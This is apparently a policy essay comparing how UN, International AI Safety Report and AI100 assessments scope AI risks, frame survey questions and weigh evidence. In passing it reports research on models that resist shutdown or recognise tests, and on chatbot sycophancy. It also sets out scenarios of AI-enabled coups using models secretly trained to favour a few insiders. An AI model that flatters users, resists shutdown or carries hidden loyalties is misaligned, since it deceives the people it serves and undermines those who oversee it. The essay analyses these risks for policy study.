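An assessment limited to general-purpose AI can cover only part of an event such as Romania's annulled presidential election. The UN panel describes reports that a platform showed test accounts content supporting one candidate several times more often than content supporting a rival. The platform disputes this, and its role is one of several contested factors in a continuing legal dispute over the annulment. Under that limit, experts could discuss any AI-generated posts in such a campaign, but not the algorithm that determined who saw them.

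The UN panel focuses on general-purpose AI but does not exclude task-specific systems, which it presents mostly as a success. Its examples include software that has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The panel also names some harms from narrower systems, including mass surveillance and algorithms that promote polarising content because it keeps people watching.

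One defence of the narrower scope is that specialised regulators already deal with many task-specific systems. The UN panel makes this point about medical diagnosis, where AI tools fit into existing rules. The argument is less convincing for social media feeds or police cameras, because many countries have no comparable regulator for them.

### Risks without benefits

The 2025 International AI Safety Report calls AI's benefits "vast" but places them outside its scope. It also says that good policymaking has to consider benefits and risks together, so it relies on others to assess the benefits. The 2026 edition keeps the focus on risks, while the UN panel has to cover both.

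According to the UN panel, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026, with help from advanced AI models, they fixed 423. An expert limited to discussing risks would report that such models can find flaws for attackers to exploit, but not that they had helped defenders fix hundreds of them.

In practice, Bengio and colleagues do not exclude benefits entirely. They say it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, and they describe the research and commercial benefits of open-weight models, which anyone can download. But they tend to mention a benefit when it offsets a risk in the same field, so earlier detection of breast cancer, which the UN panel reports, has no obvious place in their scheme. A minister weighing whether restricting a model would do more good than harm would need another source.

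Covering benefits also leaves less room to explain how a danger would arise. The UN panel has to fit crop forecasts, tutoring software and productivity studies into the same 46 pages.

### Military uses

The General Assembly ruled out military topics, so the UN panel does not cover lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator, or any other military use of AI.

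They also read the exclusion as applying to chemical and biological weapons when they involve the military. The UN panel discusses whether AI could help private individuals or groups create a pandemic, and lists this among the questions with little evidence. If a state's weapons laboratory used the same model to work on the same pathogen, the panel could not discuss it, even though the danger to the public might be as great or greater.

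The safety report also leaves out autonomous weapons, although the General Assembly did not ban it from covering them. In 2025 it classed them as narrow AI and left them to "other fora". So neither of the two main international assessments examines autonomous weapons, and each has a respectable reason. Diplomats discuss these weapons elsewhere, but a government that reads only these two reports will learn little about what AI adds to an army's power.

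### Relevant to policy but not prescriptive

Both groups of experts promise to inform policy without recommending any. The 2025 edition, for example, states that it does not comment on which policies might be appropriate. This makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same evidence.

The UN panel doesn't follow the rule strictly. Its members write that "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". They call a UN-based platform for dialogue a promising option, and they call for governance to move from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. These are recommendations in the ordinary sense. The rule probably matters more when a measure would have an obvious loser. The panel seems unlikely to advise a government to break up a particular company, for example, or to forbid an executive from using an unreleased model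 alone.

The rule also suits some risks better than others. Many remedies for misalignment are technical, such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Experts can describe how well a technique works without telling anyone to adopt it, and Bengio and colleagues do this at length. The remedies for concentrated power are mostly political, including competition law, public ownership and limits on what officials may do with AI. Experts can describe these neutrally too, but this is harder, and the corresponding chapter in 2025 covered only "Technical approaches to risk management".

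### The missing designer

An assessment's scope also depends on its definition of AI. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that official definitions have gradually removed the people who build AI. The paper compares four definitions: two from the OECD, one from the European Union's AI Act and one from the UN panel.

| Definition | Source of the system's objectives | Does it call AI "designed"? |
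|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | Yes |
| OECD, revised in 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | Yes |
| UN panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | No |

The UN panel defines AI systems as ones that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that this wording presents autonomy as inherent to AI, when a company chose to build it in. Readers then ask what the system might do, but not who set it up that way. Salvaggio links the wording to Bengio's concern about AI that behaves in ways its designers did not expect, and says companies benefit when critics treat their products as mysterious and powerful.

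The comparison partly supports this. The UN definition does omit the designer, and it omits objectives too. But the EU restored the word "designed" a year after the OECD deleted it, so the change hasn't gone steadily in one direction. The word "human" also appears in the UN report, in the sentence right after the passage Salvaggio quotes, though only to describe where training data comes from.

Elsewhere in their report, the UN panel's members often hold people responsible. They write that persuasion by AI is "engineered, not inevitable", and that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Salvaggio argues that the rest of the report undermines another such passage, in which they name design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm.

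One sentence in the UN panel's report supports Salvaggio better than the definition does. The panel writes that chatbots "have developed" sycophancy because humans prefer responses that agree with them. This attributes sycophancy to the chatbots and their users' preferences, and leaves out the companies that trained the chatbots on those preferences and could have trained them differently. A regulator who took the sentence literally might advise users on resisting flattery when it would be better to address the training.

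Bengio's influence is a weak explanation for any of this, because worrying about loss of control evidently doesn't stop him from naming developers. The 2025 safety report, which he chaired, lists among its key findings that "AI does not happen to us: choices made by people determine its future". Bengio and colleagues also explain that a model can become misaligned when a developer or user gives it a goal that is a poor substitute for the intended one.

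There is also a good case for a broad definition. If a law defines AI as a system with human-defined objectives, a company could argue that the law doesn't cover a model that picked up its objectives during training. This definition would fit misaligned systems especially badly, since they pursue goals that nobody intended. A broad definition also covers both narrow and general-purpose systems, and it can still apply as the technology changes. The UN panel notes that the term has already expanded from hand-written rules to machine learning and then to agents.

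A definition can leave people out without excusing them if the rest of the text assigns responsibility. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, regardless of what its definition says about objectives. The UN report creates no duties, so its readers depend more on its descriptions. The panel could meet Salvaggio's objection by adding that people design, train and deploy these systems, which would not narrow the definition.

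### AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment

Two arguments from 2025 describe ways of losing power to AI that are difficult to place in either international report.

In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a state needed many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep working, and enough refusals could stop the attempt. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that plotters would no longer need most of those people if AI systems could do their work. It identifies three sources of danger. The head of an institution could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that person. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others buy and trust. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that far surpasses anyone else's at tasks such as planning and hacking.

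*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about the models companies use internally, describes a similar scenario. An executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted, unsupervised access to their company's next system and begin to use it to consolidate power. Outsiders who stole the system could try the same thing.

Nobody has yet staged such a coup, so the argument depends on history and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power does not by itself show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone who predicts either must explain how influence would become harmful and why the available means of correction would fail. Davidson and colleagues argue that people's ability to refuse has been the most basic check on a coup, and that AI could remove it. It is much less certain that courts, rival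 companies and foreign governments would fail as well. Spreading powerful AI widely isn't automatically safe either, because it makes the technology harder to monitor.

The other argument does not depend on anyone plotting. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and these systems need people to function. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and workers have received around 60% of national output for over a century. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to keep those citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content.

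If AI does the work more cheaply, companies and states depend less on people. Companies that insist on human staff lose business to those that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. Each change makes the next one harder to resist, because companies that grow rich from automation can spend money to influence politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case unable to meet basic needs. They say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

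The process could look like success for a long time, because output might grow quickly and people might become richer even as they made a smaller share of decisions. Those assessing benefits could then record the growth as good news, while those assessing risks might find no specific injury to report.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This is a serious gap because mass unemployment could reduce the demand that pays for AI development, or bring to power a government determined to halt it. Kulveit and colleagues reply in part that the loss of income and the loss of political influence would reinforce each other, but they can't show that this would happen before voters reacted.

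Gradual disempowerment also fits poorly into the three categories of risk. It need not involve misalignment, because every AI system involved might do exactly what its owner asked. It isn't clearly power concentration either, because the people who lose influence might not lose it to any particular person or company.

### A coup seen through each scope

Suppose the head of an AI company and five colleagues decide to take over the country where they work. Ministries, banks and the police already use the company's model. The six have a more capable, unreleased version, and they have trained the public version to secretly favour them. They use AI to win public support, break into government networks and track opponents with facial recognition. Finally, they take command of autonomous weapons and install themselves in office.

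The UK government's edition of the 2025 safety report covers a country's dependence on one company only in a subsection on market concentration. It warns that if hospitals and banks all rely on a few AI systems, a bug in one could make them all fail at once. That is a good reason to avoid relying on one supplier, but it treats the supplier's power as a reliability problem. An official who followed the warning might demand a backup system without asking whether the supplier could turn the main one against the state. The 2026 edition no longer has this subsection, so even the reliability concern has no heading of its own.

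The secret loyalty is close to a subject that Bengio and colleagues cover in their section on loss of control, where they say that an AI system could undermine human control because someone designed or instructed it to. But they define loss of control as AI operating "outside of anyone's control", and in this scenario six people remain in control throughout. The scenario fits that definition even less if the AI obeys them more reliably.

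All three reports cover propaganda and hacking, as forms of manipulation and cyberattack. The UN panel cites one laboratory study in which a model optimised for persuasion shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. The safety reports leave out facial recognition because it is narrow AI. The UN panel can include it under surveillance, and warns that AI allows governments and businesses to monitor whole populations.

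The assessments all exclude weapons. As a result, how much of a coup plot falls within the UN panel's scope depends on who leads the plot. Most of it is in scope if an executive relies on commercial software and hacking, but most is out of scope if a general uses the army's own AI systems, even though generals have historically been more likely to attempt coups.

After the takeover, the rulers may need fewer workers and therefore the cooperation of fewer citizens. Bengio and colleagues cover part of this as a labour market risk, but they discuss jobs and wages, while Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with workers losing leverage over those who govern. The 2026 subsection on human autonomy covers critical thinking, excessive trust in AI and companion apps. It is more about a person's ability to make choices and act on them than a population's ability to overrule its leaders.

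Davidson and Hadshar were in the writing group for the 2026 edition, as were Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. At least four contributors therefore knew the arguments well, so ignorance doesn't explain why neither subject appears in a heading. One likely reason is the emphasis on risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities", although a coup that depended on the most advanced model would seem to qualify. Another may be the lack of agreed measures for power concentration.

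The UN panel comes closer than either safety report to naming the danger. Its executive summary says that AI capabilities held by a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". The panel supports the first half of that sentence with supply chain details. At several stages, including the design of AI chips and the manufacture of the most advanced ones, a single company has at least 80% of the world market. The panel also mentions the coercive power of being able to cut off another country's access to computing, and lists power concentration among the "foundational threats to democratic society".

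The report covers what happens between market share and capture in only one two-sentence item, headed "Political power concentration", which mentions data collection, human rights, regulatory capture and a lack of accountability. It doesn't identify who might seize power, which institutions would have to fail or what warning signs a government could look for. At the end of the report, the panel gives an open-ended list of subjects for future briefs, which includes the environment, child safety, space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets but not power concentration.

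## How wording and time horizon change the answers

Experts can give different answers about the same subject when their questions are worded differently. The clearest evidence comes from surveys, where researchers can randomly assign different wordings to different people. This would be hard to do with an assessment that takes dozens of experts many months to write.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report such a survey, which they ran in the autumn of 2023. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of the people contacted, had all published in one of six leading AI venues during the previous year. Most respondents saw only some of the questions, and for several topics the researchers randomly assigned them one of two or three versions. Large random groups should hold much the same opinions on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance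 would explain, the difference comes from the questions.

### Every task or every occupation

Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

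An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that does every task better should also be able to do every job. The two dates should have been close. Instead, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. (These dates are not medians of individual answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves.)

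The gap between the dates for "tasks" and "occupations" also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 editions of the survey. It was 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. Between those two surveys, a year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier, but the 2023 gap was more than five times as large as that shift.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, and the two versions differed in more than whether they asked about tasks or occupations. Only the tasks version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the occupations version, respondents first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, then named a job they thought would be among the last that machines could take over. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well choose a later date for all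 jobs. This would be an order effect, in which an earlier question changes the answer to a later one. The researchers didn't vary the order separately from the wording, so the survey can't show how many of the 69 years it accounts for. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation", or estimated when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction to estimate when machines could do the work.

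The order of the questions may also affect the answers. Experts who write about particular jobs before estimating AI's overall effect on employment might be more cautious than experts who start with what the best models can do.

Another variation changed the format of the question but not its meaning. Half of the respondents estimated how likely a milestone was within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A person with a settled view would give matching answers to both. Yet the people who gave probabilities put the 50% point for machines doing every task 34 years away, while those who gave years put it 17 years away. The numbers in the question may have served as hints, since mentioning 50 years suggests that it is a reasonable time to wait.

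The researchers could not tell which version was more accurate, so they weighted them equally. Using only one would have moved their headline date from 2047 to about 2040 or about 2057. A government deciding how soon to reform its pension system could reach different conclusions from the two dates.

### Extinction in three wordings

The survey also had three versions of a question about the worst outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw at most one version.

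| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

AI could cause extinction in ways other than loss of control, for instance if terrorists used it to design a virus. Extinction through loss of control therefore can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of every kind, but the group asked about loss of control gave a median estimate twice as high. A plausible reason is that naming a mechanism helps people imagine how an event would happen, which tends to make them think it more likely.

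The medians probably exaggerate the effect. People often answer with round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small change in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The means differ by only about three percentage points, which is more than chance would usually produce in groups this large but far less than a doubling. The same medians did appear in 2022, though, when far fewer people answered.

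The 100-year limit made little difference. The median stayed at 5%, and the slightly lower mean could be due to chance. Either the respondents expected most of the danger to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

A body drafting a mandate will therefore probably get a higher estimate if it mentions loss of control by name than if it mentions AI in general, even from the same experts. But wording doesn't always affect the answers. Grace and colleagues tested two definitions of "AI safety research" when asking how much society should prioritise it. Both listed research on long-term existential risks as an example, and one added work on measuring and reducing bias in AI models, a near-term harm that not everyone counts as a safety issue. The addition made no significant difference, and about 70% of respondents overall wanted society to give safety research a higher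 priority.

Wording had a much larger effect in a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite as a warning about their own results. College graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people had seen example odds for other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so their answers may change less with wording. Still, most people probably have an opinion about whether society should do more safety research, while few have a number in mind for the chance of extinction, which may be why wording affected the number so much more.

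### Importance now and importance later

A question that mentions a date tends to separate how important people think a problem is from how urgent they think it is. Grace and colleagues showed some respondents a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for, not what they want. Of those respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they generally did not rate working on it "today" as more valuable than working on other problems.

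An assessment of "the most important problems in AI" could feature misalignment prominently, while an assessment of research priorities for the next budget might not, even if the same people wrote both. Their answers would be consistent if they thought that work on misalignment would be easier once more capable systems existed, or that other work was equally worthwhile.

In another pair of the survey's questions, experts were more hopeful about a later date. Most respondents thought it unlikely that users in 2028 could know the true reasons for a typical advanced system's choices. For 2043, the median respondent gave an even chance that at least some advanced systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The comparison is loose because "at least some" systems is also an easier standard than "typical" ones. Reports that pair a distant date with an easy standard can make a problem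 look as if it will be solved without any effort.

### Where the forecasts stand

At least one of the 2023 forecasts now looks too cautious. The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, or by around 2045. By November 2026, the AI100 panel listed mathematics among the fields that AI is "already transforming" (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

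Answers from a newer group of experts can't be used to update the extinction figures because the organisers asked about something else. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study from late 2025 that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see feedback on the group's answers and then answer again. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 risks. They came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's press release on the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

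Asking respondents to rate probability and severity separately is better than combining them in one rating. Grace and colleagues asked how much "concern" each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, so they couldn't tell whether a worried respondent thought a scenario was likely, disastrous or both.

A survey from September 2026 is even less comparable. Dozens of current and former American officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*). Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. The officials' answer resembles the 10% median that AI researchers gave in 2023, but the researchers were estimating the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, while the officials were estimating the chance of losing control, which might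 be temporary. Anyone who quotes 5% or 10% as the opinion of AI researchers in late 2026 is relying on a three-year-old survey and on one choice of wording.

### Fixed lists

Many surveys, and most outlines for assessments, give experts a prewritten list of issues. Issues left off the list are unlikely to get much attention, while an issue listed twice under different names can get a lot. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of respondents considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario, followed by 79% for the manipulation of public opinion. These two scenarios are closely related, and combining them would have moved authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%) up to second place, level with dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

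The same survey could also support headlines that direct attention to different kinds of risk. A journalist could accurately report that 86% of AI researchers are worried about false information, or that between 38% and 51% see at least a one in ten chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

A small European study shows how much the subject of a question can favour certain items on a list. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed 29 policymakers, academics, campaigners and people from industry over two rounds in 2024. They used a policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method that aims more to bring out disagreements than to produce a consensus. In the first round, participants considered the risks AI posed to democratic societies. Concentration of power came first (55%), followed by disinformation (46%), algorithmic discrimination (41%) and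 economic disruption (32%). In another question, about emerging issues, the top two were again concentration of power, this time in a few major companies, and the chips, data centres, energy and water that AI requires.

Misalignment was not among these leading answers. A question about democracy brings to mind who holds power and what voters believe, and the same people might have ranked the risks differently if asked about human survival. But the participants' own opinions mattered too. Several wrote in the comment boxes that they worried more about near- and medium-term risks to society than about long-term existential risk. Comment boxes let people explain what a fixed list can't capture, though organisers have to read the comments and decide how much weight to give them.

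Only 22 people answered in that first round. Twelve (55%) chose concentration of power and ten (46%) chose disinformation, so two people changing their minds would have produced a tie. Only two respondents came from industry, and a panel with more company employees might have worried less about the power of companies.

Ojanen and colleagues also learned that ranking questions can force people to make distinctions they don't believe in. Participants complained that the questions were difficult because they considered many of the options equally important. In the second round, the researchers dropped ranking and asked people to rate the importance of policy options on a scale instead. Ratings allow experts to call everything important, which is more honest but less useful to a minister who has money for only a few programmes. A ranking has to put some risk last, even if the experts think that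 risk is serious.

Asking what is likely instead of what is desirable had a similar effect. Participants considered greater citizen participation in governing AI one of the most desirable policies, but also less probable and less feasible. It might therefore get a chapter in an assessment of what governments should aim for but could easily be left out of an assessment of probable developments.

These findings probably overstate how strongly wording affects an assessment. A survey respondent answers alone, often in a minute or two, while a panel of experts has months to notice that a question is ambiguous, argue about it and decide to answer a broader one. But the wording of a mandate can also influence whom the organisers recruit and what the panel members read, which doesn't happen in a survey.

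### Three panels at AI100

AI100 is a useful comparison because its standing committee kept a set of questions in place between 2021 and 2026 while AI changed. Grace and colleagues instead varied the wording among people who answered at the same time.

The first panel, in 2016, had the narrower task of describing how AI would affect life in a typical North American city in 2030. Its scope excluded military uses. One of its central concerns was that people would swing between mistrusting AI systems and relying on them too much, the kind of problem a hospital or a city government would notice.

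The 2030 cutoff limited the panel as much as the place did. The combined forecast in the 2016 survey of AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better than people by 2061. A panel that shared that expectation but looked ahead only to 2030 would have had little reason to discuss losing control of such machines. It might have reached the same view without the cutoff, but the cutoff meant its members didn't have to consider the matter.

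The committee broadened the task after feedback on the first report. It brought in more members with expertise in ethics and the social sciences, and in 2019 it chose two workshops to fund from more than 100 proposals. According to AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), one workshop studied predictions of human behaviour, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the other studied AI in the care of people who need help. Each workshop led to a question for the 2021 panel. The committee named the panel's task "Permeating Influences of AI in Everyday Life", so the panel was likely to think about loans, court sentences and health care from the start.

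The committee also wrote twelve standing questions for later panels to answer again. Eric Horvitz reasoned that it takes at least two points to define a line.

Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New report from AI100 Study Panel examines biggest promises* reproduces several of the AI100 report's questions, including ones about the roles of academia and industry, what governments should do to ensure responsible use, and AI's effect on "socioeconomic relationships". The tenth question is "What are the most pressing dangers of AI?"

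### The dangers in 2021 and 2026

The 2021 panel's answer is in AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021). Two of the five sentences in its opening paragraph deal with losing meaningful control over AI systems and with research into making systems less dependent on objectives that people can easily specify wrongly. Another warns of machines that can "spy and even kill at scale". The rest of the answer covers "many other important and subtler dangers at present".

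Those dangers fall under four headings: the belief that AI can solve any problem, the use of statistics in place of justice, disinformation, and discrimination in medicine. Three of them involve bias. The panel describes a recruiting tool that Amazon discarded because it was biased against women. Another company's applicant-screening tool treated the name Jared and high school lacrosse as the best signs of a good employee.

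The panel could also have classed its most detailed medical example as loss of control. An algorithm sold by the company Optum helped decide which patients should receive extra care. The designers excluded race from the data but had the algorithm use each patient's future cost to the health system as a substitute for how ill the patient was. Care for Black patients costs on average $1,800 a year less than care for other patients with the same medical needs, so the algorithm was biased against them. This is a simple case of a wrongly specified objective, a problem the panel had mentioned in its opening. By presenting the case as discrimination, the panel directed readers' attention to unfair data and hospital rules more than to the general difficulty of telling a machine what one wants.

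The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. The new panel answered the twelve standing questions and compared developments with the 2021 assessments. Smith lists the report's twelve main takeaways in full, and their emphasis is very different from that of the earlier answer on dangers.

| Subject | 2021 answer on "most pressing dangers" | 2026 takeaways |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Two sentences in the opening | Not named, but risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" |
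| Military AI | One sentence on spying and killing at scale | Own takeaway, as "a transformative force in active conflicts" |
| Concentration | Nothing on the power of AI companies | Own takeaway, on a small number of American and Chinese actors |
| Cyberattacks | Not mentioned | Own takeaway |
| Fake media and disinformation | One of four headings | Own takeaway, on photographs and recordings as evidence |
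| Bias | In three of four headings | Not named, but "existing ethical concerns require ever more attention" |

The comparison is uneven because the takeaways summarise the whole 2026 report, while the 2021 column covers only one answer. Some of the difference may arise because the 2021 report covered certain topics under other questions. The 2021 panel used military AI as a major case study in its answer about governments, so that report gave the subject more attention than the table suggests. Concentration could likewise fall under the question about academia and industry.

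Even so, filing can't explain all of a change this large. In 2021 the panel mentioned military AI briefly and moved on to subtler matters. In 2026 it was one of the twelve points the panel most wanted readers to remember. The takeaway on concentration is about who will own and have access to the most advanced AI, which is much closer to power concentration than anything in the 2021 answer. Loss of control is harder to judge. "Science fiction" probably refers to it at least in part, and the takeaway on cybersecurity also raises the possibility that powerful AI systems themselves might cause harm.

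### What "pressing" favours

A pressing danger is one that calls for action soon. Harm that people already suffer qualifies easily, because a panel can point to a rejected applicant or a patient who went without care. A catastrophe that may be decades away qualifies only if someone argues that prevention has to start now. If the committee had written "most severe" instead of "most pressing", the 2021 panel would have found it hard to give hiring software more space than losing control of AI, and "most neglected" might have produced a third list.

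The word "dangers" also affects the answers, because it suggests events that hurt someone, such as a cyberattack or a wrongful prison sentence. A few companies owning the best AI is a condition rather than an event, and whether it does harm depends on what the owners do later. An expert could reasonably leave it out of a list of dangers and still consider it one of the most important facts about AI.

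What counts as pressing also changes with events. Military AI was easier to call pressing in 2026 because armies were using it in active conflicts. This flexibility is useful in a question that has to last a century, because each panel can respond to current conditions. But a danger may not get much space until it has started to appear. The 2026 panel wrote that science fiction risks are "now emerging", but a government that first took them seriously at that point would have missed the years when prevention was easiest. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the panel's own warning: "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." The next report is due in 2031.

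Because the standing question about dangers stayed the same, its wording can't explain why the emphasis changed. The obvious explanation is that AI changed, since ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021 and hardly anyone used AI agents. The panel also changed. It shrank from 17 people to 12, and Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, replaced Michael Littman as chair. Constantin and idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026) together name seven of the 12 members, and of those seven only Toby Walsh had also served in 2021. The change in membership may explain some of the shift from bias towards weapons.

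The wording of a standing question constrains a panel's answer but doesn't determine it. "Pressing" gave the 2021 panel a reason to concentrate on present harms, but the 2026 panel still highlighted military AI and concentrated ownership. The 2016 task had stricter limits. It covered North American cities in 2030 and excluded military uses, so a panel working under it couldn't respond to a war in the same way. People who want a risk to receive attention probably have more to gain from removing limits like these than from improving an adjective like "pressing".

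AI100's committee could use the method of Grace and colleagues to test how much the adjective matters. Before the 2031 panel meets, the committee could ask a random half of the panel's members to list the most pressing dangers and the other half to list the most severe ones. Twelve people would be too few for reliable statistics, but the members would see both lists before deciding what to write about.

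## How rules of evidence decide which risks can be reported

An assessment can say very little about a risk that its mandate covers, because the authors lack evidence of a kind they are willing to use. For example, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found studies in which AI lowers the expertise that a private group would need to start a pandemic. But it could not say how large the danger is or what conditions would lead to an attack, even though those questions were in scope.

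Authors narrow the evidence by relying on published work, doing without data that companies keep private, writing what their colleagues will agree to, and preferring things that somebody has already counted. These habits are all reasonable, but they affect the reporting of near-term harms, loss of control and power concentration differently.

### Published work

The two main reports of 2026 do not require evidence to be peer reviewed. The UN panel cites preprints (papers posted online before a journal has accepted them), court cases and company web pages. The report by Bengio and colleagues, which appeared in February 2026, used evidence published before December 2025.

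A stricter rule that accepted only peer-reviewed articles would exclude most of the sources in one large collection. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes an MIT database of frameworks, its term for other people's lists and classifications of AI risks. Of the 74 documents in the March 2026 version, 25 are peer-reviewed articles, 26 are preprints, 15 are reports and eight are conference papers. Journal publication can also be slow. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues posted their paper in August 2024, and the journal *Patterns* published it in 2026.

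An assessment that accepted only peer-reviewed articles could still report on biased hiring software, which academics have long studied. It would miss some of the newest harms, because part of the evidence about chatbots and suicide comes from lawsuits and US Senate testimony. It would lose even more of the evidence on loss of control, since many experiments on models that recognise tests or resist shutdown first appear as preprints or company reports. It could draw on peer-reviewed work by historians and political scientists about past coups and monopolies, but it would have to leave out most of the arguments about what AI would change, such as why a coup might need fewer people, because these come largely from reports and essays by research groups.

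### What companies keep private

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a rough measure of what AI developers publish about their own systems. It tallies the results developers reported for seven leading models of 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on nine well-known capability tests and nine tests of "responsible AI", which covers qualities such as fairness, security and truthfulness. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only five of the 63 responsibility results, three of them for Claude Opus 4.5.

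The companies run other safety tests internally, so the blanks don't prove neglect, but outsiders can't compare or check those tests. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the average score on an index of how much developers disclose fell from 58 points to 40 in 2025, and that companies often disclose least about their most capable models.

For near-term harms, the missing information is mostly about scale. A company can count how many of its users mention suicide each week, while outside researchers have to work from lawsuits, surveys and samples of conversations. The UN panel notes that no provider publishes user numbers in a form that can be compared with its rivals' numbers. The panel can report how often chatbots gave harmful responses in some studies, but nobody can convert those rates into a number of people harmed.

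Evidence on loss of control depends more heavily on what developers choose to disclose, because they can test a model for months before anyone else sees it. Developers publish some unflattering results, but readers can't tell which tests a company left out. Evidence on biological weapons has a similar problem. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Assessors can report that decision but can't judge how close it was.

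Limiting assessments to public evidence probably obscures the risk of concentrated power more than any other. Assessing that risk requires knowing who inside a company can use an unreleased model, what they have used it for and who could stop them. None of the 18 tests in Stanford's comparison covers this, and companies have little reason to volunteer it. If an executive had sole control of such a model, an assessment based only on public evidence would miss it even if dozens of employees knew.

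Excluding confidential data protects readers from claims they can't check and from companies that might share only the data that makes them look good. Independent auditors with legal access could partly solve these problems by inspecting the systems and publishing their findings, as inspectors do for medicines and aircraft. The UN panel writes that without such checks, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

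### What the authors can agree on

The UN panel's report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Broad consensus is fairly easy to reach on near-term harms. Two experts may disagree about how common deepfake abuse is, but neither is likely to deny that it happens.

Disagreement is easier to report when it comes with numbers. The UN panel reports widely differing economic forecasts. Cautious economists expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while workers' share of income falls from around 60% towards zero. Readers can compare these forecasts and decide which assumptions they believe.

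Bengio and colleagues instead write that current systems lack the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. Experts with quite different fears could agree with that statement. It is informative, but a minister can't learn from it whether Bengio and colleagues put the chance of losing control by 2035 at one in ten or one in ten thousand. They could have printed a range of estimates, as the UN panel did for the economy.

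Findings about power are harder to agree on because they may amount to accusations, and several of the UN panel's members work for technology companies. The panel named ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA as dominant suppliers in the market, but described the political danger without naming anyone. The need for consensus may explain this, but it can't fully explain the neglect of power concentration, because Bengio had the final say over the February report and it still dropped its section on market concentration.

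### What somebody has counted

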